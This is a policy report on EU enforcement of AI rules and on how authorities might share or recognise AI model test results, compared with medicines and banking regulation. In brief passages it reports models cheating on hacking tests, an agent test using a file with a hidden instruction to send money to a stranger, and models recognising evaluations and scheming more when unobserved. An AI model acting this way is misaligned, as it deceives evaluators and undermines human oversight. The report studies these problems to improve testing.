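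The think tank Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) considers the legal risk fairly low for the AI Act, because the law works mainly like product regulation. It classes tests, inspections and findings of non-compliance as technical tasks that an agency could perform, but treats classifying models and judging whether a company's precautions are adequate as more discretionary. The EU also set a precedent in 2024, when it created its Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) with power to supervise and fine 40 financial groups.

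Bruegel nevertheless advises against an AI agency for now. AI rules are changing too quickly, and moving the enforcers out of the Commission would deprive it of expertise it needs to revise the rules. Bruegel also found no evidence so far that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, although improper inaction is hard to prove.

The Commission has told member states that the AI Office will stay where it is and does not need to become an agency to use its new powers, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to consider by August 2029 whether an agency is needed.

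### What the rules would mean for model testing

None of the three systems was designed for testing AI models, so applying their rules to models involves some guesswork. A lead-authority rule would probably have given Ireland most of the leading models, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their European bases there, and given France only Mistral's. One national authority would then have needed the staff to test models for the whole EU. Christoph argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed GDPR cases. Even the GDPR's new deadlines would be too long for AI models, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after it unveiled GPT-6 Astra.

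Under the GDPR's dispute procedure, however, France could object and force a vote if it thought Ireland's findings were too weak. Under the AI Act, national governments can only give advice. A right to demand a second test could catch mistakes, provided it had a short deadline.

The AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk resembles the division of banks by size, but developers of models below the threshold have fewer duties without moving to a national supervisor. A developer could avoid the duty to evaluate systemic risks by training a smaller model, though the model would remain under the AI Office. Risky loans moved to smaller banks, which suggests that the office should sometimes check capable models below the threshold.

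Authorities in the competition network tell one another when they open a case. National testing institutes could similarly tell one another and the AI Office which models and risks they were about to test. This would not require any transfer of power, and it would reveal duplicated work and risks that nobody had planned to examine. Sharing the results would be harder, because competition authorities have a legal right to exchange confidential evidence, whereas an institute that tests by agreement may have promised the developer secrecy.

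Joint teams are the most promising way to bring national expertise into the AI Office's evaluations. Zenner and Koomen propose them for developers of models with systemic risk. The teams would be part of a new enforcement agency, whose staff would work alongside officials on loan from national authorities. Bruegel proposes similar teams, but only for the DSA.

The AI Office could probably start without a new agency. The Commission already takes national experts on secondment, so a few specialists from France's INESIA or Germany's BSI could join a team that tested models under the Commission's existing powers. The Meroni doctrine would not prevent this, since the Commission would still make the decisions. Unlike an outside expert hired for one evaluation, the team could follow a developer from model to model. Its members would already know the company's safeguards and earlier results when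 a new model arrived, which would help if they had only a few weeks to test it.

The banking comparison is weakest on staffing. Every euro-area country had bank supervisors to contribute in 2014, but few member states employ people who can test the most capable AI models. The AI Act does not oblige member states to lend any, and an institute with a handful of specialists might not want to send two of them to Brussels. The most experienced public testers in Europe work for UK AISI, which is outside the EU.

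However, the loss of local knowledge that banking researchers found should matter less for AI. No national authority in the EU has private knowledge of OpenAI or Anthropic comparable to what a German supervisor may have gained about a German bank over decades.

Secondment could also make developers less open with the institutes, since their specialists might later join a team that could recommend a fine. The Commission could forbid seconded staff from using or sharing what they learned in their other job, but then each side would gain less from the exchange.

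## How medicines regulators recognise each other's work

Banking supervisors and competition authorities in the EU mostly share work within the EU. Medicines regulators also share work with authorities outside the EU, which makes them a useful comparison for AI, where the main national testing institutes are British and American.

In medicines regulation, people use the term "mutual recognition" for three different practices. EU countries recognise each other's approvals, so a medicine that Portugal has assessed can go on sale in Denmark without a full second assessment. The EU and the US recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each decides for itself which medicines to approve. Britain's "International Recognition Procedure" is a form of reliance, in which the British regulator uses a foreign assessment but makes the decision itself. The success of one practice is weak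 evidence that another would work, because governments that trust each other's factory inspectors may still refuse to accept each other's judgments on whether a product is safe enough to sell.

### One assessment for the whole EU

The EU handles its most innovative medicines through a central procedure, which is compulsory for products such as gene therapies, medicines from biotechnology and most medicines for rare diseases. The company submits a single application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). National regulators supply the experts for EMA's scientific committees, one of which examines the evidence on the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. The time limit for the evaluation is 210 days, according to the European Commission's *Authorisation procedures*, but it can be extended if the committee has further questions.

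The committee can only make a recommendation. EMA's *Authorisation of medicines* explains that the European Commission takes the legally binding decision, within 67 days of receiving the recommendation. An approval is valid in every EU country and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

This division of labour fits the Meroni doctrine, since EMA provides the technical judgement and the Commission keeps the discretion. The Commission can depart from EMA's opinion if it explains its reasons in detail. If a national government raises an important scientific question that EMA has not addressed, the Commission can send the application back to EMA. A refusal bars the medicine from the whole EU, so the company cannot then apply to a more lenient national regulator.

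The EU has just rewritten these rules. The new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most of their provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. The old time limits apply until then.

### Approvals that pass from one country to another

Many other medicines, including a large share of generic copies, go through national regulators. A company that wants to sell such a medicine in several EU countries sends all of them the same application and asks one to act as the "reference member state". That country writes the assessment report, and the others are expected to accept it. The procedure is called mutual recognition if a country has already approved the medicine, and the decentralised procedure if none has.

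The table compares the current time limits with the new ones. The current limits for the shared national procedures come from the part of the EU's medicines directive headed *Placing on the market* (2007). The new limits come from the Council of the EU's final compromise texts of February 2026 for the directive and the *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026).

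| Step | Current limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised: EMA's evaluation | 210 days | 180 days, or 150 for medicines of major public-health interest |
| Mutual recognition: reference country sends its report | 90 days | 30 days, or up to 90 if another country wants it updated |
| Mutual recognition: other countries approve the report | 90 days | 60 days |
| Decentralised: reference country writes its report | 120 days | 105 days |
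| Decentralised: other countries approve the report | 90 days | 75 days |
| Both national procedures: each country issues its own authorisation | 30 days | 30 days |

Mutual recognition can take 210 days today, even without a dispute. Under the new rules it can take 120 days, or 180 if another country asks for an updated report. Outside testers may have only a few weeks with an AI model before its release.

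A country may reject the reference country's report only if it sees a "potential serious risk to public health", and it must explain its reasons in detail. The dispute then goes to a coordination group with one representative from each member state, which has 60 days to reach agreement. If the group fails, EMA's committee has another 60 days to give an opinion, and the Commission makes a final decision after consulting the member states. All the countries involved, including the reference country, must comply within 30 days. Countries that accepted the report can authorise the medicine in the meantime if the company asks.

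A country that sees an urgent danger to public health can also suspend a medicine on its own territory, provided it tells the Commission and the other countries by the next working day. EU-level arbitration then settles whether the suspension should last.

EU countries have the strongest form of recognition in medicines, and it depends on an authority that can settle disputes. They accept each other's reports partly because the European Commission can overrule them if they refuse without good cause. No institution could settle such disputes between the EU, the UK and the US.

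Shared decisions can also make it difficult to hold anyone to account in court. *From integration to exclusion*, a legal study of these procedures, points out that judicial review is still divided between national and EU courts, while the decisions combine work from several authorities. A company that objects to the reference country's scientific assessment may have to challenge the decision of another country that merely accepted it.

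### Factory inspections across the Atlantic

Regulators inspect medicine factories for good manufacturing practice, a set of rules meant to ensure that every batch has the quality the regulator approved. Unless regulators agree to recognise each other's inspections, a factory in Ireland that exports to America can expect inspectors from both sides to check much the same things.

The EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 with an annex on these inspections, but the annex was "never fully implemented", according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They revised the annex in 2017, and the new version took effect on 1 November that year.

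The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to satisfy themselves that the other side's inspectors were good enough. The EU confirmed this for the FDA in June 2017. The FDA took much longer because it assessed the EU's inspectorates country by country. France, Italy and Spain were in the first group, Ireland followed in June 2018, and Germany only in June 2019. Slovakia was last, on 11 July 2019, and the agreement then covered human medicines from the whole EU. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reported that the FDA's assessments of the 28 countries that were then members had taken five years. By then, 21 years had passed since the agreement was originally signed.

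EU importers normally have to test each batch of a foreign medicine again when it arrives. Full coverage has let them skip this test since July 2019 for human medicines made and tested in the US, if the manufacturer certifies the batch. This comes close to accepting a foreign test result, although the manufacturer runs the test and the regulators vouch only for the system in which it is run.

The agreement has never covered the approval of medicines. It excludes some products, such as human blood and tissues, and does not yet apply to vaccines, medicines made from plasma, advanced therapies or medicines still in trials. Either side may still inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time, but is supposed to do so only in exceptional cases.

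The scope has grown slowly since 2017. Veterinary medicines were added in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the EU authorities responsible for them in May 2026. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to use FDA inspections of factories in other countries, such as India or China. This last arrangement is reliance, since each authority decides case by case whether it can postpone its own inspection.

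The agreement clearly removed a legal reason to repeat inspections, but how much work it has saved is uncertain. In *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, the Belgian regulator FAMHP expected the two sides to avoid duplicated effort, but EMA gives no count of the inspections avoided. A simple comparison of inspections before and after would be hard to interpret, because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted travel within a year of full coverage.

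### How often the FDA and EMA agree

A company that wants to sell a new medicine on both sides of the Atlantic still needs two approvals. If the two agencies almost always reached the same decision, the second review would seem wasteful.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Kashoki and colleagues, which compared FDA and EMA decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed in 91% to 98% of cases, according to Lau and Seifert's summary in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (2025). They differed on the other two to ten applications, mostly because they interpreted the evidence of effectiveness differently.

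In 2021 the FDA and EMA disagreed over Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, largely about how much proof to demand. The FDA approved it in June because it cleared a protein called amyloid from patients' brains and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help them. In December EMA's committee recommended against approval because the link between clearing the protein and getting better had not been established.

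Lau and Seifert's broader count is better evidence about which medicines reach each market than about how the regulators judge them. Between 2013 and 2023 the FDA approved 583 new drugs and EMA 424. Both agencies approved 347 of them, while only the FDA approved 185 and only EMA approved 42. These single-agency approvals don't necessarily reflect disagreement, since the company may never have applied to the other agency. Nine of the 42 were for COVID-19, and the FDA had allowed the use of some such products under emergency authorisations, which are not full approvals.

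Agencies can also reach the same decision after analysing the evidence differently. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through its faster procedures and that other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 decisions, EMA used the same main trial or trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. In Australia, five of 18 decisions matched the FDA's in full, yet these reviews took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the rest. The samples are small, and a study of approvals cannot show how often the other regulators refused approval. The results suggest that agreement saves little time unless a regulator has a procedure that lets it skip some of the work.

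Separate reviews can also make patients wait longer for new drugs. In *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs*, the FDA approved 15 of 17 drugs first, and the median gap between the American and European approvals was 363 days. Slower European reviews seem to explain much of the gap, since FDA reviews took about 270 days less at the median. Some of the drugs date from the 1990s, so the gap may be different today.

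A second regulator's review seldom changes the result. When it does, the regulators usually disagree about whether the medicine works well enough. A regulator that automatically accepted foreign approvals would save time on most medicines, but it would give up its say on the few where it would have reached a different decision.

### Sharing a review without sharing the decision

Several programmes try to save some of this effort while leaving each regulator to make its own decision. Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, a company submits a cancer drug to the FDA and to partner regulators in other countries at about the same time, and the reviewers can discuss the application as they work. The Access Consortium, a group of regulators from Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK, goes further and divides parts of the assessment among its members. RAPS's *Euro Roundup*,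 a news digest for regulatory specialists, listed both among the routes to the British market that involve reliance.

Regulators can also cooperate before there is anything to assess. EMA and the FDA offer parallel scientific advice, in which a company discusses the design of its planned studies with both agencies at once. The agencies may still give different advice, but the company learns this before spending years on a trial that only one of them would accept. The new EU regulation encourages a similar arrangement between EMA and the bodies that assess whether a new medicine is worth its price.

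The UK's procedure is the most fully developed example of reliance. After leaving the EU, Britain first relied on the European Commission's approvals, then extended reliance to other regulators in January 2024. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now accepts assessments from reference regulators in Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore, Japan, the US and the EU, including the EU's national authorities. Eglovitch (2024), in *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*, reported that the first product approved this way was Amgen's cancer drug Xgeva.

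The September 2025 version of the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* sets out two routes. The 60-day route is for straightforward cases, where the foreign approval is less than two years old and the manufacturing process is the same. The 110-day route is for cases that need closer review, including the first medicine of a new type, gene and cell therapies, and medicines whose main evidence comes from trials without a comparison group. If serious objections remain at day 110, the application moves to the normal national timetable of 210 days.

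MHRA can reject an application if it finds the evidence too weak, whatever the foreign regulator decided. It also protects itself in three less obvious ways:

- The foreign regulator must have carried out a full review of its own, so MHRA will not rely on an assessment that itself relied on somebody else's.
- The company must hand over every version of the foreign assessment report, and MHRA accepts no redactions except of personal information.
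- The company must disclose whether any other reference regulator has refused the medicine or withdrawn its approval, and explain why.

The company supplies all these documents, so the foreign regulator does not have to do anything. Britain could therefore set up the system alone, without negotiating a treaty with each of the seven.

### Choosing the assessor

These arrangements give companies some choice over who examines their product. In the EU's decentralised procedure, the company picks the reference country, and the new directive keeps that right. Companies therefore have an incentive to look for a lenient assessor, since the other countries can object only on serious public-health grounds.

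There is little good evidence on how companies choose a reference country. They might look for a lenient regulator, but they might also want one that has staff available or knows the type of medicine well. A country's popularity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its regulator is weak.

In Britain, at least, a company's choice of reference regulator can affect how quickly its medicine is approved. The head of the British procedure told Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* that companies using EMA can expect approval within 60 days, while those using another regulator may wait longer. A company with approvals from both EMA and the FDA therefore has a reason to present EMA's. The difference may be due to British rules still being close to the EU's, rather than to EMA being easier to satisfy, since an application goes to the slower route if the foreign assessment relied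 on guidelines that MHRA has not adopted.

Other rules make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable verdict. Under the new directive, a national authority must turn away an application if another EU country is already examining the same medicine, and direct the company to the shared procedures. EMA publishes its refusals, as well as the reasons when a company withdraws an application before the committee gives its opinion. Together with Britain's disclosure rule, this makes it difficult for a company to hide a failure with one regulator from the next.

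### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A company needs an authorisation to sell a medicine in the EU, so there is always an official decision for another authority to recognise, and the company has to produce the evidence for it. AI developers can release a model in the EU, the UK or the US without official approval, so a testing institute could pass on only a test result, which covers only what the developer let it test.

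Medicines also change less than AI models do. The MHRA treats two products as the same only if they contain the same ingredients in the same amounts and come in the same form. A company that wants to change an approved medicine usually has to apply again. In the weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, OpenAI changed how readily the model refused dangerous biology requests, so an authority that accepted SecureBio's first result would have been wrong about the released model.

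Methods for testing AI models are also much newer. Medicines regulators have had decades to agree on how to run a clinical trial and what standards a factory should meet. Models have cheated in UK AISI's hacking tests, and they became too capable for its hardest one sooner than the institute expected. If several governments agreed to accept one institute's results now, a flaw in its method could mislead all of them.

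The high rate of agreement between the FDA and EMA is probably a poor guide to how often AI testers would agree. The two agencies largely review the same trials, which the drug company ran and paid for. AI institutes often run their own tests, sometimes on different versions of a model and with different settings, so they can disagree about the facts before they consider how much risk is acceptable.

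Repeating a review also causes less delay for AI models than for medicines. A second review of a medicine can keep it from patients for months, which is the best argument for recognition. An AI company can release a model while testers are still working, so a repeated test mostly uses staff time and computing power. Delay would be a much stronger argument for recognition in AI if governments required testing before release.

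### What still carries over

The agreement on factory inspections may be a more useful model for AI than the procedures for approving medicines. A factory makes many batches, so an inspection remains informative about later ones. A developer's security, training methods and internal testing similarly outlast any one model. An audit of them could be useful to several authorities for a year or more, while a test of a single version might be out of date in weeks. The obstacle is that AI has no detailed equivalent of good manufacturing practice for inspectors to check against.

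Under the same agreement, the FDA needed five years to assess 28 inspectorates, even though the field had established standards and the governments on both sides were willing. Far fewer institutes test frontier models, so checking their competence should take less time, but the work would have to start well before anyone needed the results. Otherwise, a promise by governments at a summit to recognise each other's tests could end up like the 1998 annex.

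Reliance suits AI better than binding recognition because it needs no treaty or common arbiter, and the authority that receives a report can still reject it. The British practice of getting documents from the company is particularly attractive, because an institute would not have to break a promise of secrecy to a developer. The developer could give UK AISI's full report to the AI Office, if its agreement with the institute allowed that. MHRA's refusal to accept second-hand assessments would also be worth copying. Without that rule, three governments could each announce that a model was safe when only one had tested it.

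Parallel advice could start even sooner. The AI Office, UK AISI and CAISI could each tell a developer, before testing began, what evidence they would want about, say, biological risks. The developer might then be able to satisfy all three with one well-designed set of tests, without any of them giving up authority. The classified American hacking benchmarks would be hard to include in this arrangement.

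Within the EU, the centralised procedure is the closest parallel, because the Commission already has the final say on both medicines and general-purpose AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) shows that a central body can rely on experts from national authorities year after year. EMA gets most of its money from industry fees, whereas the AI Act sets no fee for general-purpose models.

EMA also has few experts to draw on in some specialised fields, and many of them are involved in clinical research on medicines, which can give them a conflict of interest. According to the Council of the EU text, it may still be in the public interest to hear from such experts before an assessment is final, while keeping them out of the discussions and the decision. The AI Office will face a similar problem and could treat evaluators with recent contracts from developers the same way. It would still need enough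 independent specialists of its own to judge what those evaluators said.

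## Joint tests, recognised results and the cost of repetition

A medicines regulator that relies on a foreign report can be fairly sure that both authorities examined the same product. But AI testers have had to learn by experiment what must match before one institute can use another's score. The public evidence comes mainly from two American-British tests in late 2024 and three exercises that the Network ran between November 2024 and July 2025.

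### The American and British tests of 2024

In autumn 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October. They presented the work as a joint evaluation in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, but according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), they had run "separate but complementary tests" in parallel. They shared the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

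In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on a second model, OpenAI's o1. They covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

This arrangement was easy to agree on because each government kept its own methods and neither had to accept the other's findings. But since the tests differed, they provided little evidence of whether two institutes running the same test would get the same result.

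### One model, three scores

In the Network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models). On a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet Singapore recorded 89.9% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

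The teams exchanged code and logs and found two causes. Their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

A second gap came from differences in how the teams prompted the model, not from a bug. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in the UK's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The US team had spent time refining its instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The US and UK scores differed by 9.4 points, although each team had reported a margin of error below half a point, because those margins covered only chance variation within each team's method. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the US team's run.

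### Testing in other languages and testing agents

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second joint testing exercise. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) presented the exercise's first results in Paris in February 2025. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
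|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Unnamed; two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | Over 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm; a separate hacking strand | 156 leak and fraud tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
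| Members known to have run models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the language tests, describes how Singapore ran both models in all ten languages and other institutes translated prompts and checked the answers. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English.

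A third model had also graded the answers, less reliably in some languages than in others. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the model graded it as acceptable. An institute that relied on automated grades from abroad could therefore accept errors that only speakers of its own language would notice.

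Local law can also change how reviewers judge an answer. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* had expired, so a prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement no longer tested for it.

In the third exercise, testers gave agents tasks such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the larger model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in about 14% to 35%. The two grading models disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases. A few agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity as asked, but advised people to use "such simulations responsibly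 and ethically".

In the hacking strand, British, Australian and EU testers varied one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, reduced one model's success and left the other's unchanged. Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive model as Model E, but the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F. Anyone planning a new test from the summary alone could adjust the temperature of the wrong model.

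The summary also warns that faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved these tasks in another way, but their scores may understate what they could do.

These exercises tried out testing methods, and no regulator could have used them to clear a particular product. The published results of the language tests do not show which scores are Mistral Large's and which are Gemma 2's. In the third exercise, the institutes withheld the models' names.

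### Who ran the models

The Network lists ten members, but not all of them tested models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each member did in each of three exercises. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States took no part in the third.

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models in it. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three exercises, and Australia ran its own tests in two. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada translated prompts, reviewed answers and helped to analyse the hacking results.

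Canada is wealthy, so lack of money is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The two countries may have agreed to specialise, but public documents do not show whether they did. The report on the first exercise names only the three leads and does not record the other seven members' roles.

Anyone relying on the results still needs to know how the work was divided. A report naming ten institutes does not mean that ten tests were run, and an institute that only reviewed answers may be unable to repeat a disputed run. The EU AI Office itself ran hacking tests on open models a year before it gained its enforcement powers.

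The United States stayed in the Network after missing the third exercise, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims there as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. Those aims are more compatible with shared technical standards than with any duty to accept foreign results.

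### What the members agreed in 2026

The San Diego talks produced a list of agreed practices, which the AI Security Institute published in February 2026 as the Network's coordinator for the year. Under these practices, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, report how uncertain the result is, and check transcripts for errors even when resources are limited. The members could not agree on how flexible a common report template should be.

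More specific guidance followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES. It tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model's version, the company that hosted it, the exact test code and all settings. They should refine their instructions on one set of questions and keep a separate set, typically 20% to 30% of the total, for the final score, because otherwise they may tune the test until it overstates the model's ability.

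The guidance also applies to the disagreement over the reading test. Institutes should always mark answers in the same way, but they may word the questions differently for different models to find the most each model can do. The American score was closer to that maximum, and the British score was closer to what a user asking a plain question might get. Both are useful if the institute states which one it is reporting.

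The document covers only tests that can be marked automatically, mostly of capability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's conduct and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Tests of these kinds produced the most worrying findings about GPT-6 Astra and its successor. AISI says the members plan to work on agents next.

### What an authority needs before it accepts a result

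First, the result must concern the right version of the model. The model's name alone may not identify the version. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals during the last weeks of testing. Even an unchanged model can behave differently if the company hosting it compresses it to save money or sets it up badly. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate large differences. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's supplier can update it without notice, so a correct result may soon stop applying. The second authority should therefore ask the developer to confirm in writing which version the institute tested and what has changed since.

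The tester must also have had enough access. AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio aimed to follow, requires adequate access, computing power and time, and freedom to choose methods and present results. If a tester had only two days and could not switch off the safeguards, its failure to find a dangerous ability would be weak evidence that the model lacks one.

The authority also has to know the method and how often it goes wrong. The Singaporean error in the mathematics test was found only because three teams compared their logs. A margin of error for chance variation in a score is not enough, because it leaves out faults in marking and poorly chosen instructions. Institutes could estimate how often they miss a problem by testing models in which someone else has planted one.

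The tester should be competent and independent. The joint exercises show how to test competence inexpensively: an institute can run a benchmark that others have already run and explain any difference in the results. This would be much faster than the FDA's assessments of European factory inspectorates. Independence is harder to judge, because a public institute with no financial tie to a developer may still hesitate to offend it when the developer controls access to the next model.

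Finally, the institute needs permission to pass the result on. An agreement with a developer may restrict who sees a report. For a foreign regulator to use the report, that restriction would have to change before testing began. Lee and colleagues suggest a registry in which agencies could share verified safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A registry would help authorities find each other's work, but they would still need permission to read it.

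An authority can apply these conditions less strictly to findings that a model has a dangerous ability. If an institute has logs of a model breaking into a well-defended network, another authority mainly needs to check that the logs are genuine and concern the right version of the model. If the institute found no such ability, the authority also needs to know how thoroughly it tested. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for evaluations to be reproducible and relevant to real conditions, so its signatories should be producing much of this evidence.

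### Secret tests and models that recognise them

Classified American hacking benchmarks fail the condition on method because they are meant to be secret. The US government could tell the AI Office that a model had crossed its threshold, but the AI Office could not check the questions or the marking. It would also struggle to use the result in a penalty case, where the developer has a right to answer the Commission's findings. The AI Office could still respond to the result by running its own test.

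Trade secrets create a narrower problem. A full report may describe how a safeguard works or how to defeat it, which both the developer and the public have an interest in keeping private. Canada's institute favours what AISI calls "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold dangerous data sets and successful attacks. This is enough for most readers, but an authority relying on another body's work to clear a model would need to see more, perhaps by inspecting the material at the institute without taking a copy.

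A model that recognises when it is being tested can undermine a result even if the testers share everything. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in a model's internal activity. The company found them in about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark, 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

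Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, and Anthropic had not measured behaviour alongside these figures. But OpenAI and Apollo Research saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the danger with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and an authority will tolerate a rate of 10% in ordinary use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests, its rate in ordinary use is 25%. A second institute running the same kind of test would also find about 5%, and its result would seem to confirm the first.

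More runs would not show whether a model behaves well only when a test is obvious. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models, each tried equally often in obvious tests and in realistic conditions. One behaves well in every test and badly in every realistic case, while the other behaves well half the time in both. Their average scores are identical, so only a comparison between the two settings can tell them apart. A second tester who disguised the test as ordinary work could therefore add more than one who repeated it exactly.

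### What a second tester adds

The value of a second test depends heavily on whether the testers miss the same faults. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 models each have one serious fault, and two testers each detect such a fault 70% of the time. The first tester misses 300 faults.

| How the testers' misses are related | Share of the first tester's misses that the second also misses | Faults that both miss | Extra faults the second finds |
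|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 90 (9%) | 210 |
| Partly shared | 65% | 195 (19.5%) | 105 |
| Identical | 100% | 300 (30%) | 0 |

In each case, the percentage of faults that both testers miss is the first tester's 30% miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed faults that the second tester also misses. In the middle case, this is 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195.

A less skilled tester can be the better choice if its methods are different. Suppose the first tester misses 30% of faults and the second misses half, but their misses are independent. Together they would miss 15%, fewer than the 19.5% that two more skilled testers with partly shared blind spots would miss.

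Serious faults may also be rare. If one model in ten had a serious fault, authorities would need to test about 48 models a second time to find one extra fault if the two testers' misses were independent, and about 95 if the misses were partly shared. Repeating tests also produces more false alarms. If each tester wrongly flagged 5% of sound models, two independent testers would between them flag almost 10%, and someone would have to investigate every case.

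Nobody has published the real detection rates or how far institutes' misses overlap. The Network's exercises compared scores on known questions rather than looking for unknown faults. Its guidance may increase or reduce the overlap. NAAIMES recommends established testing software, such as the British program Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, because using it reduces institutes' own mistakes and makes it easier for them to repeat each other's work. But if every institute used the same program and questions, a flaw in either could mislead them all. Institutes would be sensible to share standards for recording and marking results while keeping some of their tests different.

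### Three ways to schedule the tests

The order of the tests affects both the delay and the quality of the second result. In another invented example, a full test takes 14 days. A top-up, in which the second tester reads the first tester's report and tests what it left out, takes five.

| Arrangement | Days until both testers finish | Total days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| One full test after another | 28 | 28 |
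| Two full tests in parallel | 14 | 28 |
| A full test, then a top-up | 19 | 19 |

Two full tests in sequence would not have fitted into SecureBio's 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas either of the other arrangements would.

If there is time, sequential tests let the developer fix the model after the first test and the second tester check the fix. Parallel tests are fastest, but the developer has to support two teams at once, and both teams may spend their time on the same easy questions. If the developer then changes the model, both results may be out of date.

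The top-up needs the least work, but it works only if the first institute can share its report quickly. The second tester may also trust the report too much and miss a risk that the first wrongly dismissed.

Two institutes could avoid some of this by dividing the risks before they received the model and testing in parallel. But only one institute would then examine each risk, and at the detection rate in the example, it would miss 30% of faults. Both institutes should therefore probably test for the few risks that could do the most damage.

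### What repetition costs

No institute appears to have published a measured cost of testing the same frontier model twice. NAAIMES tells evaluators to balance thoroughness against expense but gives no amounts, and it treats the use of cheaper versions of tests as an open question. Developers have not published how much staff time they spend supporting each outside tester.

According to partial figures, UK AISI's hardest simulated network took five months to prepare, while GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts on it would total only about $2,000 at the median cost. Building the environment was the main expense for this kind of test, so a second institute would save far more by borrowing the environment than by just skipping the runs. Lending it would carry risks, since a leak could let developers train models on it.

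The amount of human checking is harder to reduce. In the leak and fraud strand of the July 2025 exercise, running 156 tasks in nine languages with two agents produced about 2,800 records for reviewers to read. The grading models could not replace the reviewers because their grades differed from human grades too often.

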